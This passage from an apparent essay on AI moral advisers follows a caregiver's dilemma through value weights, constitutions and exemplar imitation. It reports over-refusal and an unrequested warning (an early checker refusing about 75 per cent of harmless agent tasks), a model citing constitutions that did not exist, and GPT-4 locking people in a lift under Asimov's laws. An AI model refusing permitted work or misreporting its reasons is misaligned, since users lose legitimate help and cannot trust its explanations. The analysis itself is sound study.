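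A better defence of weights is that the ratings are wrong. If falling from 4 to 2 is worse for Ana than falling from 8 to 6, the scale should reflect that. Suppose each point below 4 counts as four points. Care at home then gets 9, 0 and −4, the care home gets −8, 9 and 8, and the day centre's ratings stay the same. With the sliders still at 8, 5 and 3, the day centre beats care at home by 69 to 60 before division by 16, and the care home gets 5. Additive scoring can therefore favour a compromise if points count for more in the right parts of the rating scales. But Ana can't set this with her sliders, so the designer or the model would have to guess where she wants points to count for more.

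### How much a point is worth

In the theory that Keeney and Raiffa set out in 1976, a weight measures how much value a person gains when an outcome moves from the bottom of a stated range to the top (Marttunen, Belton and Lienert, 2018, *Are objectives hierarchy related biases observed in practice?*). The range can run from the worst to the best of the available options, or from the worst to the best possible outcome. A weight on safety is therefore more specific than a rating of how important safety is, which is what users seem to be giving when they set a slider marked "safety".

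The choice of range can change the advice Ana gets. Suppose the system stretches each scale so that the worst available option gets 0 and the best gets 10. *The benefits of global scaling in multi-criteria decision analysis* (Monat, 2009) describes this as standard practice. Care at home now gets 10, 0 and 0, and the care home gets 0, 10 and 10. With the sliders still at 8, 5 and 3, the two options tie at 80/16, although neither the facts nor Ana's values have changed. To restore the old result, she would have to multiply each weight by the share of the original scale that the options cover. That share is eight tenths for the promise and six tenths for the other two values, so her weights would become 6.4, 3 and 1.8.

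People rarely adjust their weights that much. In *The Effect of Attribute Ranges on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurements* (von Nitzsch and Weber, 1993), participants changed their weights less than the theory requires when the range changed. Monat reports that they averaged 0.34 on an index where 1 means a full adjustment and 0 means none. When Fischer (1995) had people rate the importance of each attribute directly, as they would with a slider, the index was only 0.12. Beattie and Baron, whose work Monat also reviews, found no effect of range in five of six experiments. They suspected that people have a "true weight" for each attribute that doesn't vary with context, and that this has a moral basis. If so, users of a moral adviser may be especially unwilling to adjust their weights.

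Monat shows how this can go wrong with a buyer who puts 70 per cent of the weight on price and 10 per cent each on fuel economy, performance and style. Three cars cost $15,900, $16,000 and $16,100. The stretched scale turns a price difference of little more than 1 per cent into the full 10 points. The cheapest car, a Cavalier, wins with 7 points, while the most expensive, an Accord, gets 3 despite being better in every other respect. (Monat prints the Accord's score as 0.3, but his ratings add up to 3.) Ana could get equally poor advice if she compared two care homes with nearly identical safety records.

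Monat's solution is to set the ends of each scale at the best and worst that the person has experienced or can imagine, and leave her importance weights unchanged. This suits people who won't adjust their weights, but Ana would have to know what the ends mean. The care home should score 0 on the promise if 0 means moving her father there and visiting every day, but much more than 1 if 0 means never seeing him again.

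### Dividing a value into parts

The number of sliders matters as well as their ranges. Splitting "safety" into two sliders, both at 5, reversed the advice Ana received. She could have prevented this by dividing the original 5 between the two sliders. But the advice reverses once they add up to more than about 7.7, so even setting both at 4 would reverse it.

Experiments suggest that people don't share out the weight properly. In *The Effects of Splitting Attributes on Weights in Multiattribute Utility Measurement*, Weber, Eisenführ and von Winterfeldt (1988) asked participants to weight the attributes of three objectives, which the researchers had divided into three, four, five or six attributes. Objectives described in more detail received significantly more weight. This happened with several methods of eliciting weights, though the effect was somewhat weaker when the weights were inferred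 from judgments of whole options. Weber and colleagues think this happens because details come to mind more easily when they are spelled out. In *Quantifying and Mitigating the Splitting Bias and Other Value Tree-Induced Weighting Biases*, Jacobi and Hobbs (2007) offer another explanation, that people start from equal weights and adjust them too little. They use this idea in a model to estimate and correct the bias.

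Marttunen and colleagues report that the bias appeared in every experiment on splitting that they found, and persisted even when researchers told participants to avoid it. They also examined 61 real environmental and energy decisions and concluded that the way analysts group objectives can substantially affect the weights. Earlier studies had found that an objective's weight, averaged over a large group of people, tends towards 1/n, where n is the number of objectives. If that holds for moral advisers, the average user would give keeping promises about 11 per cent of the weight on Savulescu and Maslen's list of nine values, and dependability about 5 per cent on Schwartz's list of 19. Individual users could still differ greatly, and Marttunen and colleagues found no general tendency towards equal weights in the real decisions.

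The wording of an entry can have a similar effect. Marttunen and colleagues describe an experiment on pollution control in which participants gave emission levels too much weight compared with the illness that emissions cause. If an adviser listed "a nurse on duty at night" instead of "father's safety", Ana might give the nurse more weight than the safety the nurse provides.

### Swing weighting

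Montibeller and von Winterfeldt (2015), in *Cognitive and Motivational Biases in Decision and Risk Analysis*, class both range insensitivity and splitting as biases that are hard to correct. For range insensitivity, they recommend showing people the ranges and using swing weighting. In swing weighting, Ana would first imagine an option with the worst available score on every value, which is 1 for the promise, 3 for safety and 2 for her own life. She would choose the value she most wanted to raise to its best available level and give that improvement 100 points. Then she would rate the other improvements against it.

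Suppose she gives 100 points to raising the score for her father's safety from 3 to 9, 80 to raising the score for her promise from 1 to 9, and 50 to raising the score for her own life from 2 to 8. The care home brings the first and third improvements, worth 150 points in total, while care at home brings only the second, worth 80. The care home now ranks higher, although her sliders favoured care at home. The swing answers deserve more trust because they concern changes she can picture.

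With swing weighting, care at home beats the care home only if the improvement on the promise matters more to her than the other two improvements together. This is very nearly the question she brought to the adviser. The method makes the question clearer, but she still has to answer it.

Swing weighting reduces range insensitivity without removing it. In Fischer's experiments, the index rose from 0.12 with direct weights to 0.62 with swing weights, and reached between 0.63 and 0.78 when people stated how much of one thing they would give up for another. With an index of 0.62, Monat's car buyer would still give price 51 per cent of the weight, and the Cavalier would still beat the Accord by 5.07 to 4.94. *Analyzing anchoring bias in attribute weight elicitation*, a study of students choosing a mode of transport, also concludes that swing weighting gives too much weight to minor attributes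 and too little to major ones.

### Thresholds and strict priorities

Ana could also tell the adviser what she won't accept. If she sets a minimum of 4 on every value, the system removes any option that falls below it on any value and scores the rest, which leaves only the day centre. Any minimum above 2 and up to 4 gives the same result, so she doesn't have to be very exact. With a minimum of 2, care at home also passes and gets the highest weighted score. With a minimum of 5, no option passes.

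Separate minimums for each value don't need a common scale. Ana can decide how much danger is too much without working out what it is worth in broken promises. Some philosophers think a choice can be justified because it is good enough, even if it isn't the best. The drawback is that tiny changes can decide whether an option passes. If the system lowered its rating for Ana's own life at the day centre from 4 to 3.9, no option would pass, and the system would need another rule.

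Other users want one value to come first whatever happens to the rest. Griffin calls this trumping, where any amount of one value, however small, is worth more than any amount of another. Sliders that stop at 10 can't imitate this, but weights of 121, 11 and 1 can if all ratings are whole numbers from 0 to 10. One extra point on the promise then adds 121 to the total, while full marks on both other values add 120.

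*Formal Raising* (Drechsler and Plump, 2026) presents a small program that uses strict priorities directly. The program takes a list of the principles each possible action violates. It compares two actions at the highest priority first and moves down until the number of violations differs. If an attacker asks where someone is, the program ranks a lie above the truth because protecting life has priority over truthfulness, so nobody has to write an exception for lying. A designer can also mark a principle as a hard rule, so that an action that breaks it loses to any action that breaks no hard rule. If the number of violations is the same at every level, the program reports that it cannot decide.

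In Drechsler and Plump's example ranking, protection of life comes first and keeping commitments comes last. Ana's promise would therefore matter only if the options tied on every value above it. The decision could depend on whether someone classed the risk of a fall as a "substantial danger to human life". If the risk in care at home counted as one and the risk in the care home didn't, care at home would be rejected, even if the difference in risk was slight. Ana could move commitments to the top, but care at home would then be chosen however dangerous it became. Drechsler and Plump present the ranking only as an illustration, and accept that a fixed order may be too rigid and may need thresholds or priorities that depend on context.

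Strict priorities applied to Ana's ratings never select the day centre, because it isn't the best option on any value. They can select it if they are applied to yes-or-no violations instead. If any rating below 4 counts as a violation, the day centre has none, so it wins in any order of priority. But the program then treats a 3 the same as a 0.

### Ranges instead of exact weights

Ana might prefer to give a range for each weight, such as 6 to 8 for the promise, 4 to 6 for safety and 2 to 4 for her own life. Care at home beats the care home when the promise's weight is more than three quarters of the other two weights combined. It wins at 8, 4 and 2 but loses at 6, 6 and 4. An honest adviser would tell her that either option can win within her ranges, and that the result depends on how the promise's weight compares with the other two combined.

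Ranges of weights handle small improvements better than exact weights do. A room nearer the nurses raises the care home's score under every weighting, but it doesn't make the care home win under all of them, so Ana can remain torn. The philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's account of value supports this approach. On his account, one option is better than another if rationality requires preferring it, and two options are on a par if rationality permits preferring either. If Ana could reasonably adopt any weighting within her ranges, then care at home and the care home are on a par for her. Someone who attributes her hesitation to vagueness could do the same calculation and say that it is indeterminate which option is better.

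Users may get useful advice just by ranking their values in order of importance. *Decomposition, interdependence and precision in multiattribute utility measurements* treats weights as random quantities, first with no information about them and then with only their rank order. With Ana's ratings, if every possible weighting is equally likely, care at home wins under about 33 per cent of weightings and the care home wins under the rest. Once she says that the promise matters most, care at home wins under about 92 per cent of the weightings that remain. These percentages are not the chance that care at home is right, and they depend on the scale. If the system stretches the ratings to fit the available options, the shares for care at home fall to 25 and 75 per cent, though the day centre still loses under every weighting.

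An adviser that tells Ana she may choose either option also needs to remember what she chose. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a person who chooses a musical career over a legal one, later switches to a slightly worse legal career than the one she turned down, and then switches to a slightly worse musical career than her first. Each choice looks reasonable, but she ends up worse off than she began. Similarly, Ana could move her father into a care home, bring him back with less help than she could have had at first, and then move him to a slightly worse care home than the first.

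Broome answers that choosing the care home over care at home also means choosing it over any worse version of care at home. Ana may change her mind later, but to do so she has to disown her earlier decision. Chang thinks Ana can give herself a new reason to stay with one of two options on a par by committing herself to it. On either view, the adviser should ask what has changed before it scores the options again, especially since each move could unsettle a man with dementia.

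## Choosing or writing a constitution

Ana thinks her promise binds her until her father himself wants to move. No single weight on "promises" could express that, but one sentence can, and a constitution consists of such sentences. Hers might have four clauses:

1. Keep my promise that my father will never live in a care home, unless he tells me, clearly and after thinking about it, that he wants to move into one.
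2. Do not leave my father in serious danger.
3. Do not let looking after him ruin my health.
4. Ask him what he wants before anything changes, and take his answer seriously.

She could also choose a text that someone else has written. In both cases a language model has to turn general sentences into advice about one man and three options.

### How a text guides a model

Developers first used constitutions to train models. Bai and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, introduced the method in 2022 as Constitutional AI. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes its steps. The developers write a list of principles and collect a model's answers to harmful requests. A copy of the model criticises each answer using one randomly drawn principle, and the original model revises the answer in response. After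 several rounds, each with a new principle, the developers train a new model on the revised answers. In a second phase, the new model writes pairs of answers, and a judge model labels which answer in each pair better follows a randomly drawn principle. Reinforcement learning on these labels makes the favoured kind of answer more likely.

Because the judge applies one principle at a time, a condition has to be in the same clause as the rule it limits. If Ana moved "unless he wants to" into a separate clause, some labels would be based on the promise without the exception. The procedure also has no step for deciding which of two conflicting clauses takes priority, so the trained model ends up with some balance between them that nobody chose.

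Training a model for every user would be expensive, so Ana's text is more likely to go into a prompt, which gives the model all four clauses each time it answers. Another possibility is a separate model that checks the first one's work. In *Personalized Constitutionally-Aligned Agentic Superego*, Watson, Amer and colleagues (2025) built such a checker for AI agents, systems that plan and carry out tasks such as shopping or sending emails. Before the agent acts, the checker compares each plan with the user's chosen texts and can allow the plan, block it, suggest a change or ask the user what she wants. A checker for Ana's adviser would examine draft advice instead of plans.

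OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which describe how the companies' models should behave, both place some company rules above anything a user writes, so Ana's text would still rank below those rules. She might rarely notice, since they mostly concern more serious matters than care homes, but a clause about locking her father's door at night could conflict with one. Watson and colleagues encountered a mild example of this problem when they used an OpenAI model to monitor an agent's reasoning. The model often added a warning to plans that broke none of the user's rules, which they traced to OpenAI's apparent policy on revealing a model's internal reasoning.

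### Creed Constitutions

Users of Watson and colleagues' system can choose from a library of ready-made rule sets called Creed Constitutions, including ones for vegans, Jewish dietary law, Hindu principles and material suitable for schoolchildren. They can set how strictly the system follows each creed, from 1, a "gentle suggestion", to 5, an "absolute mandate". A fixed set of rules against serious harm, the "universal ethical floor", applies whatever the user selects. A prototype portal lets people publish creeds, search for other people's and "fork" them, which means making a copy and adapting it. If someone had published a creed on duties to ageing parents, Ana could fork it and add her exception.

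Most of these examples are easier than Ana's. Whether a dish contains pork is a factual question, and religious communities have often settled the borderline cases, but nobody has settled what counts as keeping her promise.

Watson and colleagues emphasise benchmark results that measure how well the checker stops harmful requests. On HarmBench, a collection of prompts designed to trick models into giving harmful answers, the checker cut the share that succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash from 9.1 to 2.1 per cent. On AgentHarm, which gives agents harmful tasks, it raised the same model's refusals from 52.6 to 99.4 per cent. But the checker used only the ethical floor in these runs and no user-chosen creed, so the results can't show whether it follows a vegan's creed or Ana's.

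A system that refused everything would also do very well on harmful requests. With Gemini, an early version of the checker raised refusals of AgentHarm's harmless tasks from about 5 per cent to about 75 per cent. Watson and colleagues then rewrote parts of the ethical floor, telling the checker, for example, to assume that a user with access to an account is allowed to use it. With Claude Sonnet 4, two main revisions cut refusals of harmless tasks from about 52 per cent to 2.27 per cent, the same as without the checker, while the system still refused 96.6 per cent of harmful ones. This is the most encouraging result for users who write their own texts, because it required only rewording, not retraining a model.

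Watson and colleagues describe planned tests of named creeds. One would test whether the checker stops a shopping agent from buying anything with nuts for a user with a severe nut allergy. That would be a good test of fidelity, since everybody can agree on the right answer. For a similar test of Ana's text, people would first need to agree on what the text requires.

One informal trial suggests that a model given too much text can follow it less faithfully. The researchers loaded 28 creeds at once for a picnic-planning task. The model referred to only a few of them and justified its plan by citing "Rawlsian" and "Trauma-Aware" constitutions that did not exist. Four clauses are much easier to follow, but a user who collected creeds from a portal could soon have more than the model would fully apply.

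### Where Ana's clauses agree and conflict

Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, offer a simple way to find out how much a list of principles settles. They take two possible answers and ask which one, if either, each principle favours on its own. The principles are in consensus if at least one favours an answer and none favours the other, which leaves the judge nothing to decide. They conflict if two favour different answers, and they are indifferent if none favours either, and in both cases the judge has to decide.

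Ana's options compare as follows. The clause about asking her father doesn't favour any option until he has answered.

| Options compared | Promise clause favours | Danger clause favours | Health clause favours | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Care at home, care home | Care at home | Care home | Care home | Conflict |
| Day centre, care home | Day centre | Care home | Care home | Conflict |
| Day centre, care at home | Neither | Day centre | Day centre | Consensus |

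The text can select the day centre, which no setting of Ana's three sliders could. Its clauses work like minimum standards, but without numbers. Suppose that caring for her father at home all day would put him in "serious danger" or "ruin" her health, but caring for him only at night would do neither. The day centre is then the only option that complies with every clause.

All this depends on what "live in a care home" means. If the model interprets the promise as covering days spent among strangers, the promise clause favours care at home over the day centre, and the last row shows a conflict instead of a consensus. The model therefore has to interpret the clauses before it can check whether they conflict.

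Sometimes two clauses conflict however they are read. If Ana's father starts falling at night and she cannot prevent it, the danger clause requires her to move him, but the promise clause, whose only exception concerns his wishes, forbids it. Her text doesn't rank the two. She could add that danger always comes first, but that has the drawbacks of any strict priority. She could instead add an exception to the promise for nights when he is not safe at home, which is more precise but covers only the danger she has thought of.

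The model must also decide whether there are exceptions Ana didn't write down. A lawyer might argue that by naming one exception, she ruled out all others. Someone who knew her might reply that she wrote down the exception on her mind that day. The phrase "clearly and after thinking about it" also doesn't specify how long her father's wish must last, which matters a great deal with dementia. If he agrees to move on Monday and has forgotten by Tuesday, the model must decide whether Monday's answer counts.

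He and colleagues give an example of how far a model can go beyond the wording of a rule. They told GPT-4 to operate a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A couple who seemed not to know about a lockdown against a deadly virus asked to go to the lobby. The model locked them in the lift for their own safety. When the researchers told it that time had passed, it released them on the grounds that keeping them longer would do more harm than good, a calculation the first law does not mention.

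Razeghi (2026), in *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves*, argues that a longer list cannot remove this problem, because any general principle leaves open which facts matter, how broadly it applies and how it weighs against other principles. He draws on hermeneutics, the philosophical study of interpretation. When a case is unclear, a system may ask a question, give a tentative answer, refuse, or offer more limited help, and each of these is already a way of applying the text. One reading can also shape the next in a conversation. If the adviser tells Ana that two weeks of respite in a care home don't count as living there, it will be harder for it to object to a six-week stay.

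### Five models, one clause

He and colleagues measured how often models disagree about whether an answer complies with a rule. They reworded 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for Claude as commands, such as "support and encourage life, liberty, and personal security". Five open models with 27 to 70 billion parameters then judged answers from real chatbot conversations. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, one on recognising a right to equality and the other on desiring only humanity's benefit, there was disagreement in more than 85 per cent of conversations.

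Requiring all five to agree is a strict test. If each model independently departed from the usual verdict 13 per cent of the time, all five would agree in only about half of the conversations, since 0.87⁵ is about 0.5. For them to disagree in 85 per cent of conversations, each would have to depart from it much more often, about a third of the time.

Much of this disagreement may come from how models judge responses that have nothing to do with a rule, rather than from how they interpret the rule. Most people who talk to a chatbot aren't discussing equality. If asked whether a soup recipe "clearly recognizes" a right to equal treatment, one model might say no because the recipe doesn't mention the right, while another might say yes because the recipe doesn't violate it. He and colleagues point out that Constitutional AI never checks whether a rule applies to a situation. Ana's clauses would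 always apply to questions about her father's care, so models might agree more about them.

When a rule's wording and its purpose led to opposite verdicts, all five models usually followed the purpose, though on a few rules most of them followed the wording. In Ana's case, following the purpose of her promise could rule out the day centre or permit a good care home, depending on what the model takes that purpose to be.

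One way to reduce disagreement is to tell the model how to read the rules. He and colleagues wrote 12 reading instructions based on the canons that courts use to interpret statutes, and tried them on the five rules with the most disagreement. Without an instruction, disagreement was at or near its highest on all five. Most of the instructions reduced disagreement on some rules, but only a few helped on others. Ana could add an instruction such as "Read my promise by its exact words."

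The other remedy is to rewrite the rule. For this test, one model played 12 interpreters by following each reading instruction in turn. Another model proposed new wordings, and the researchers kept those that caused the least disagreement. They measured disagreement by entropy. If p is the share of interpreters who say that an answer complies, and they can say only yes or no, entropy is

D = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p).

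Entropy is 0 when all 12 agree, 1 when they split evenly, and about 0.41 when one dissents. For the five rewritten rules, average entropy fell from 0.27–0.41 to 0.02–0.10.

One of the five rules became weaker as it gained consistency. "Your response must discourage and oppose torture" became "must not promote or condone" it, and entropy fell from 0.265 to 0.027. Most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning, but the new rule requires less, since a soup recipe that never mentions torture satisfies it and not the original. If a tool changed Ana's "take his answer seriously" to "do not ignore his answer", models would probably agree more about whether she had complied, but the rule would lose most of what she meant. He and colleagues accept that their method improves consistency without guaranteeing that a rule keeps its author's intent.

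### Writing clauses that a model follows

Models can agree with each other without following a constitution faithfully, because they might all misread a clause in the same way. Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, came closer to testing whether a model follows each clause. They trained one copy of a small model on all 58 principles of an Anthropic constitution and another on 15 of them, chosen by a statistical method that removes principles that mostly lead to the same choice of answer as others. Both copies and the original model then answered 300 requests from a dataset on harmlessness. For each principle, a judge model compared the trained copy's answer with the original's to decide which followed it better.

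If training had made no difference, the trained copies would have won half of these comparisons. On average they won slightly fewer, 45.5 per cent with 58 principles and 45.9 per cent with 15. They did best on a principle against aggression, with about 63 per cent, and worst on one about ethical sensitivity, with 23 and 21 per cent. But they became better at resisting prompts that try to get round a model's safeguards, scoring 0.580 and 0.679 on a test where the original scored 0.447. A model can thus become safer without following the principles in its constitution any better on average, which is a good reason not to treat refusal benchmarks as evidence that a model follows its constitution.

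The judge was another small model, Llama-3-8B, and may have misread some principles. The requests may also have favoured certain clauses. For example, a curt refusal is clearly not aggressive, but it does little to express concern for humanity. Kyrychenko and colleagues think models do better with clear rules about what to avoid than with abstract ideals.

A separate test of wording points partly the other way. In 1,800 conversations, a model used each of 185 principles to choose between two answers, and researchers checked whether its choices matched people's. They matched more often when the principle described what an answer should contain than when it described what to avoid. The odds of a match were 27 per cent higher, enough to raise a 55 per cent match rate to about 61 per cent. Principles about actions did slightly better than those about character traits. However, the test measured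 whether a principle leads to answers that people like, so a user with unusual values may want clauses that do badly on it.

Kyrychenko and colleagues cite earlier work by Kundu and colleagues, who found that training on a few general principles about the good of humanity made a model relatively harmless, but that specific principles were better for steering the details of its behaviour. Advice about a father's care depends on details, so Ana should probably be specific where she has a definite view. However, her constitution will then give less guidance on questions she did not foresee, such as whether to sell his flat.

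People who don't know how to start can use an interactive tool such as ConstitutionMaker, which Petridis and colleagues built for working out principles to put in a chatbot's prompt. Models can also tidy up what people write. When Kyrychenko and colleagues had a model convert 185 items into a standard form, 88.5 per cent needed no correction. The rest did, so a user should read the tidied version before adopting it.

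She could check it against the criteria in *Beyond Preferences* (2026), a proposal for deriving constitutions from people's reasons. The criteria include coherence (the principles don't contradict one another), feasibility (the AI can act on them) and whether anyone could twist a principle for malicious ends. Pursuing coherence above all else would be a mistake. Buyl and colleagues point out that dropping controversial principles or making the rest more specific reduces conflict but may leave more cases that no principle covers. Ana could remove every conflict between her three options by deleting the promise clause, but the text would then give no guidance about the promise.

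### Who decides, the text or the model?

Buyl and colleagues fear that constitutions hide who really decides. When principles conflict or don't apply, the person or model comparing the answers uses their own judgment, yet the result still appears to follow from the principles. They call this "alignment-washing". They also think the way models tend to interpret principles raises the question of why anyone should have them at all. The danger may be greater with a personal text than with sliders. An adviser can quote Ana's danger clause to support the care home or her promise to support care at home, and in either case she may believe that her own words settled the matter.

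Their figures support part of this charge. They took 21 principles from a public consultation and used GPT-4o to judge which of two answers each principle favoured. The principles conflicted in 15 to 20 per cent of the answer pairs in two widely used datasets. The share would surely be higher for a moral adviser, since people seek moral advice when their principles conflict. Even when the principles agreed, the people who had labelled the data chose the other answer in 28.9 per cent of cases in one dataset and 14.4 per cent in the other. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so in 9.3 and 6.9 per cent of cases respectively.

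But these people and models had not been given the principles. The datasets came without a full list, so Buyl and colleagues applied their own afterwards, and they asked the models only which answer was better. The figures therefore show how far ordinary judgments depart from that list, not how often a model would overrule clauses it had been told to follow. GPT-4o's score of under 1 per cent also means little, because GPT-4o had determined what the consensus was.

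Razeghi proposes recording discretion so that it isn't hidden. Legal systems accept that judges have discretion as long as they give reasons that others can review, and he would have AI systems keep a similar log of why one principle overrode another. Drechsler and Plump's program, which ranks principles strictly, still reports that a lie violates truthfulness when it recommends lying to protect a life. If an adviser recommends the care home against Ana's father's wishes, it should likewise tell her that she would be breaking her promise, rather than reinterpret the promise so that nothing seems to be broken.

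Inspection works better for Ana than for the public reading a company's constitution, because she wrote the text, sees the advice and knows what she meant. If the adviser takes "live in" to include a two-week respite stay, she can correct it and add the correction to the text as a precedent. She can also record her reasons. He et al. note that lawmakers leave records of their debates, which help courts interpret unclear laws, whereas Constitutional AI has nothing comparable. If Ana promised because her father had seen his own mother neglected in a home, one sentence saying so would help the model more than another definition.

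An explanation is useful only if it is true, however, and the model with 28 creeds cited texts nobody had written in its reasons. Ana can check an explanation by deleting a clause and asking again. If the advice and its reasons stay the same without the danger clause, that clause probably didn't cause them. She should run such checks on advice the system writes itself. Razeghi argues that tests with ready-made answers, like the pairs in Buyl and colleagues' datasets, cannot measure how often a model would have stopped to ask a question.

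Because Ana can amend her constitution, she could keep adjusting the exception until it permits what she already wants to do. People sometimes discover what they believe this way, but they can also use it as an excuse. If the adviser kept earlier versions, she could at least see which clause she changed and when.

### Weights by another name

The adherence dial brings back the numbers that a written text seemed to avoid. Suppose Ana selects a creed on family duty and sets it at 4, and one on patient safety at 3. When they conflict, the system has to decide what a 4 means against a 3. Watson and colleagues suggest, as an idea still in development, that each creed should have a weight and that the system should choose the option with the lowest total "violation cost". If wᵢ is the weight of creed i and sᵢ(a) is how severely option a violates it, the cost is

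K(a) = Σᵢ wᵢ × sᵢ(a).

This is equivalent to additive scoring. If severity is 10 minus the option's rating, the option with the lowest total penalty always has the highest weighted score. With the dials as weights, a care home that violates family duty with severity 6 gets a penalty of 24, and care at home that violates patient safety with severity 7 gets 21, so Ana should keep her father at home. If the system rated the severity of the family duty violation at 5, the care home's penalty would be 20, and she should choose the care home instead. The choice is no longer settled by the constitution's text, and the difficulties of value weights return.

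The dial's top setting, 5, is an "absolute mandate" that should never be overridden, but in a sum it counts only slightly more than 4. Breaking a creed set at 5 with severity 4 would score 20, while breaking two creeds set at 3 with the same severity would score 24, so the system would break the mandate. To prevent this, it would have to treat 5 as a strict rule and the lower settings as weights. Watson and colleagues do want thresholds that separate minor violations from major ones, and they want the system to ask the user when a dilemma is serious.

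A dial also applies to a whole creed. If Ana put her four clauses in one creed and set it at 3, she would soften the danger clause as much as the promise clause. She could make each clause a separate creed, but that would be much like having four value sliders with longer descriptions.

A text without a dial can still have weights in practice, because a model that applies it repeatedly will favour some clauses over others. Buyl and colleagues estimate these preferences much as chess federations rate players, from how often each principle wins when two conflict. If r and r′ are the ratings of two principles, the first wins with probability

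1 / (1 + e^−(r − r′)).

If Ana's promise clause won three out of four conflicts with her danger clause, its rating would be about 1.1 higher. She couldn't learn this from reading the clauses, but she would also have to look at the cases, because a model that kept the promise except when the danger was grave could produce the same rating as one that favoured the promise three times out of four for no reason.

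## Naming a person to emulate

Ana's four clauses left the model to decide how much danger is "serious" and whether the exception to her promise applies. She might prefer to leave such decisions to someone whose judgment she trusts. Suppose her aunt Rosa nursed her husband, who had dementia, at home for six years until he died, and Ana has never known anyone to handle it better. Rosa has since died, but she left about two hundred letters. Ana could give these to an AI adviser and ask what Rosa would do.

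Rosa would then be Ana's exemplar, the person whose judgment or character the adviser imitates. Other users might name a philosopher or a religious teacher. Giubilini and Savulescu point out that we have all at some point asked ourselves what someone we admire would do.

### Admiration before definition

*Exemplarist Virtue Theory* (2010), by the American philosopher Linda Zagzebski, turns this habit into a moral theory. She models it on an account of how words get their meaning that Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam developed in the 1970s. People talked about gold for thousands of years without knowing its atomic structure, because they could point to samples and use "gold" to mean whatever was the same stuff. Zagzebski thinks "good person" similarly means a person like Confucius or Francis of Assisi, whom people can recognise as good before anyone knows what makes them so.

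In Zagzebski's theory, people identify moral exemplars through admiration. She considers this emotion generally trustworthy when it survives reflection and other people's criticism, and she adds that we have no better guarantee that sight or memory is trustworthy. She then defines the other moral terms by reference to admirable people. A virtue is a trait we admire in them, and a good state of affairs is one they aim at. A right act is one that an admirable person would take the balance of reasons to favour in the circumstances.

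If she is right, Ana can trust Rosa's judgment without being able to state the principles behind it, and Rosa may not have been able to state them either. Perhaps Rosa could tell whether her husband's "I want to go home" meant that he was in pain or bored. This fits Dancy's doubt that moral judgment needs principles at all. *EudAImonia*, an essay on AI and virtue ethics, attributes to Aristotle the similar view that practical wisdom does not reduce to axioms. The essay adds that people can learn such wisdom from the character of an "embodied" teacher, which a chatbot cannot offer.

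Exemplars may also motivate people better than scores do. Admiring someone makes people want to imitate them, which is why Zagzebski recommends her theory for moral education in *Moral exemplars in theory and practice* (2013). But she doesn't offer it as a way to make decisions. She compares a moral theory to a map of the world, and notes that satellite navigation gets people around a city more efficiently than a map but teaches them less about its layout. An adviser that only reported Rosa's verdict would likewise give users an answer efficiently but teach them less about morality.

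Giubilini and Savulescu suggested for a different reason that an adviser could report what "moral paragons or leaders" had chosen. They were answering the objection that a relativist adviser would serve a psychopath as well as a saint. Other people's choices would give users a standard besides their own, and so move them towards what Giubilini and Savulescu call "rational intersubjectivity".

The suggestion fits awkwardly with the rest of their design, in which the adviser is dispassionate, unaffected even by love or compassion. For Zagzebski, a virtue is partly a disposition to feel an emotion that leads to action, so Rosa's choices were good partly because she loved her husband. Software can report those choices without loving anybody, but if it treated her feelings as a bias to correct, it would remove some of what Ana admires.

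### Three ways to imitate someone

The easiest method is to prompt a language model to answer as a certain person would. The model relies on whatever it learned about that person in training. It will have learned a great deal about a famous philosopher, including his critics' caricatures of him. It will have learned nothing about Rosa, so it would probably answer as a generic kindly aunt with no particular views.

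Retrieval gives the model relevant passages from Rosa's letters. The software cuts the letters into passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with Ana's question, finds the passages whose numbers are closest and adds them to the prompt. Ana can read those passages and judge whether they support the answer. However, the passages closest in meaning may not be the most useful. If Ana asks about care homes, the software will find the letter in which Rosa complains about the one near her house. It may miss the letter in which Rosa told an overworked friend to stop being a martyr, which never mentions care homes but may be better evidence of how she would have advised Ana.

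Developers can also fine-tune a model on the person's writings, so that it can pick up habits of phrasing and argument that nobody could list in a prompt. But its answers no longer come with passages that Ana can check, and it might learn Rosa's phrasing but not her judgment from two hundred letters.

### Telling Dennett from his model

In *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on the works of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher best known for his work on consciousness. They asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and collected four answers to each question from the model without selecting the best. Participants saw all five answers to each question and tried to pick out Dennett's.

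The 25 experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer 51 per cent of the time. Guessing would have given 20 per cent, and the researchers had expected 80. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's. The 302 readers of a philosophy blog did nearly as well, at 48 per cent. The 98 ordinary participants, who had to say which answer came from a human philosopher, did little better than guessing.

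Allowing for lucky guesses, as with the ranked feeds, the experts recognised Dennett's answer about 39 per cent of the time. This estimate is rough, because an expert can rule out one or two answers without being sure of the rest, but it is still low for people who knew his work well.

For a moral adviser, though, reaching the exemplar's conclusions matters more than sounding like him. An answer can sound like Dennett and get his position backwards, and an expert might spot a machine's answer by its style even when Dennett would have agreed with every word. Dennett's own opinion of the machine's answers is therefore more informative. According to Vice's *In Experiment, AI Successfully Impersonates Famous Philosopher*, he thought most of them were pretty good and would have put his name to a few, but he called some nonsense. The ordinary participants' results suggest that a user who hadn't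 read Dennett would have trouble telling the good answers from the nonsense.

Today's models are much stronger than GPT-3 and may imitate Dennett better. But *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a review of language models in research, still relies on the Dennett experiment to describe how well they imitate philosophers. Testing moral advice would need a different design. The person being imitated could write down what she would do in some new dilemmas, and researchers could compare her verdicts with the model's. They should also test a model given only her general outlook, such as "utilitarian". If that model matched her verdicts equally well, the more detailed imitation would have added only her style.

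### The Peter Singer chatbot

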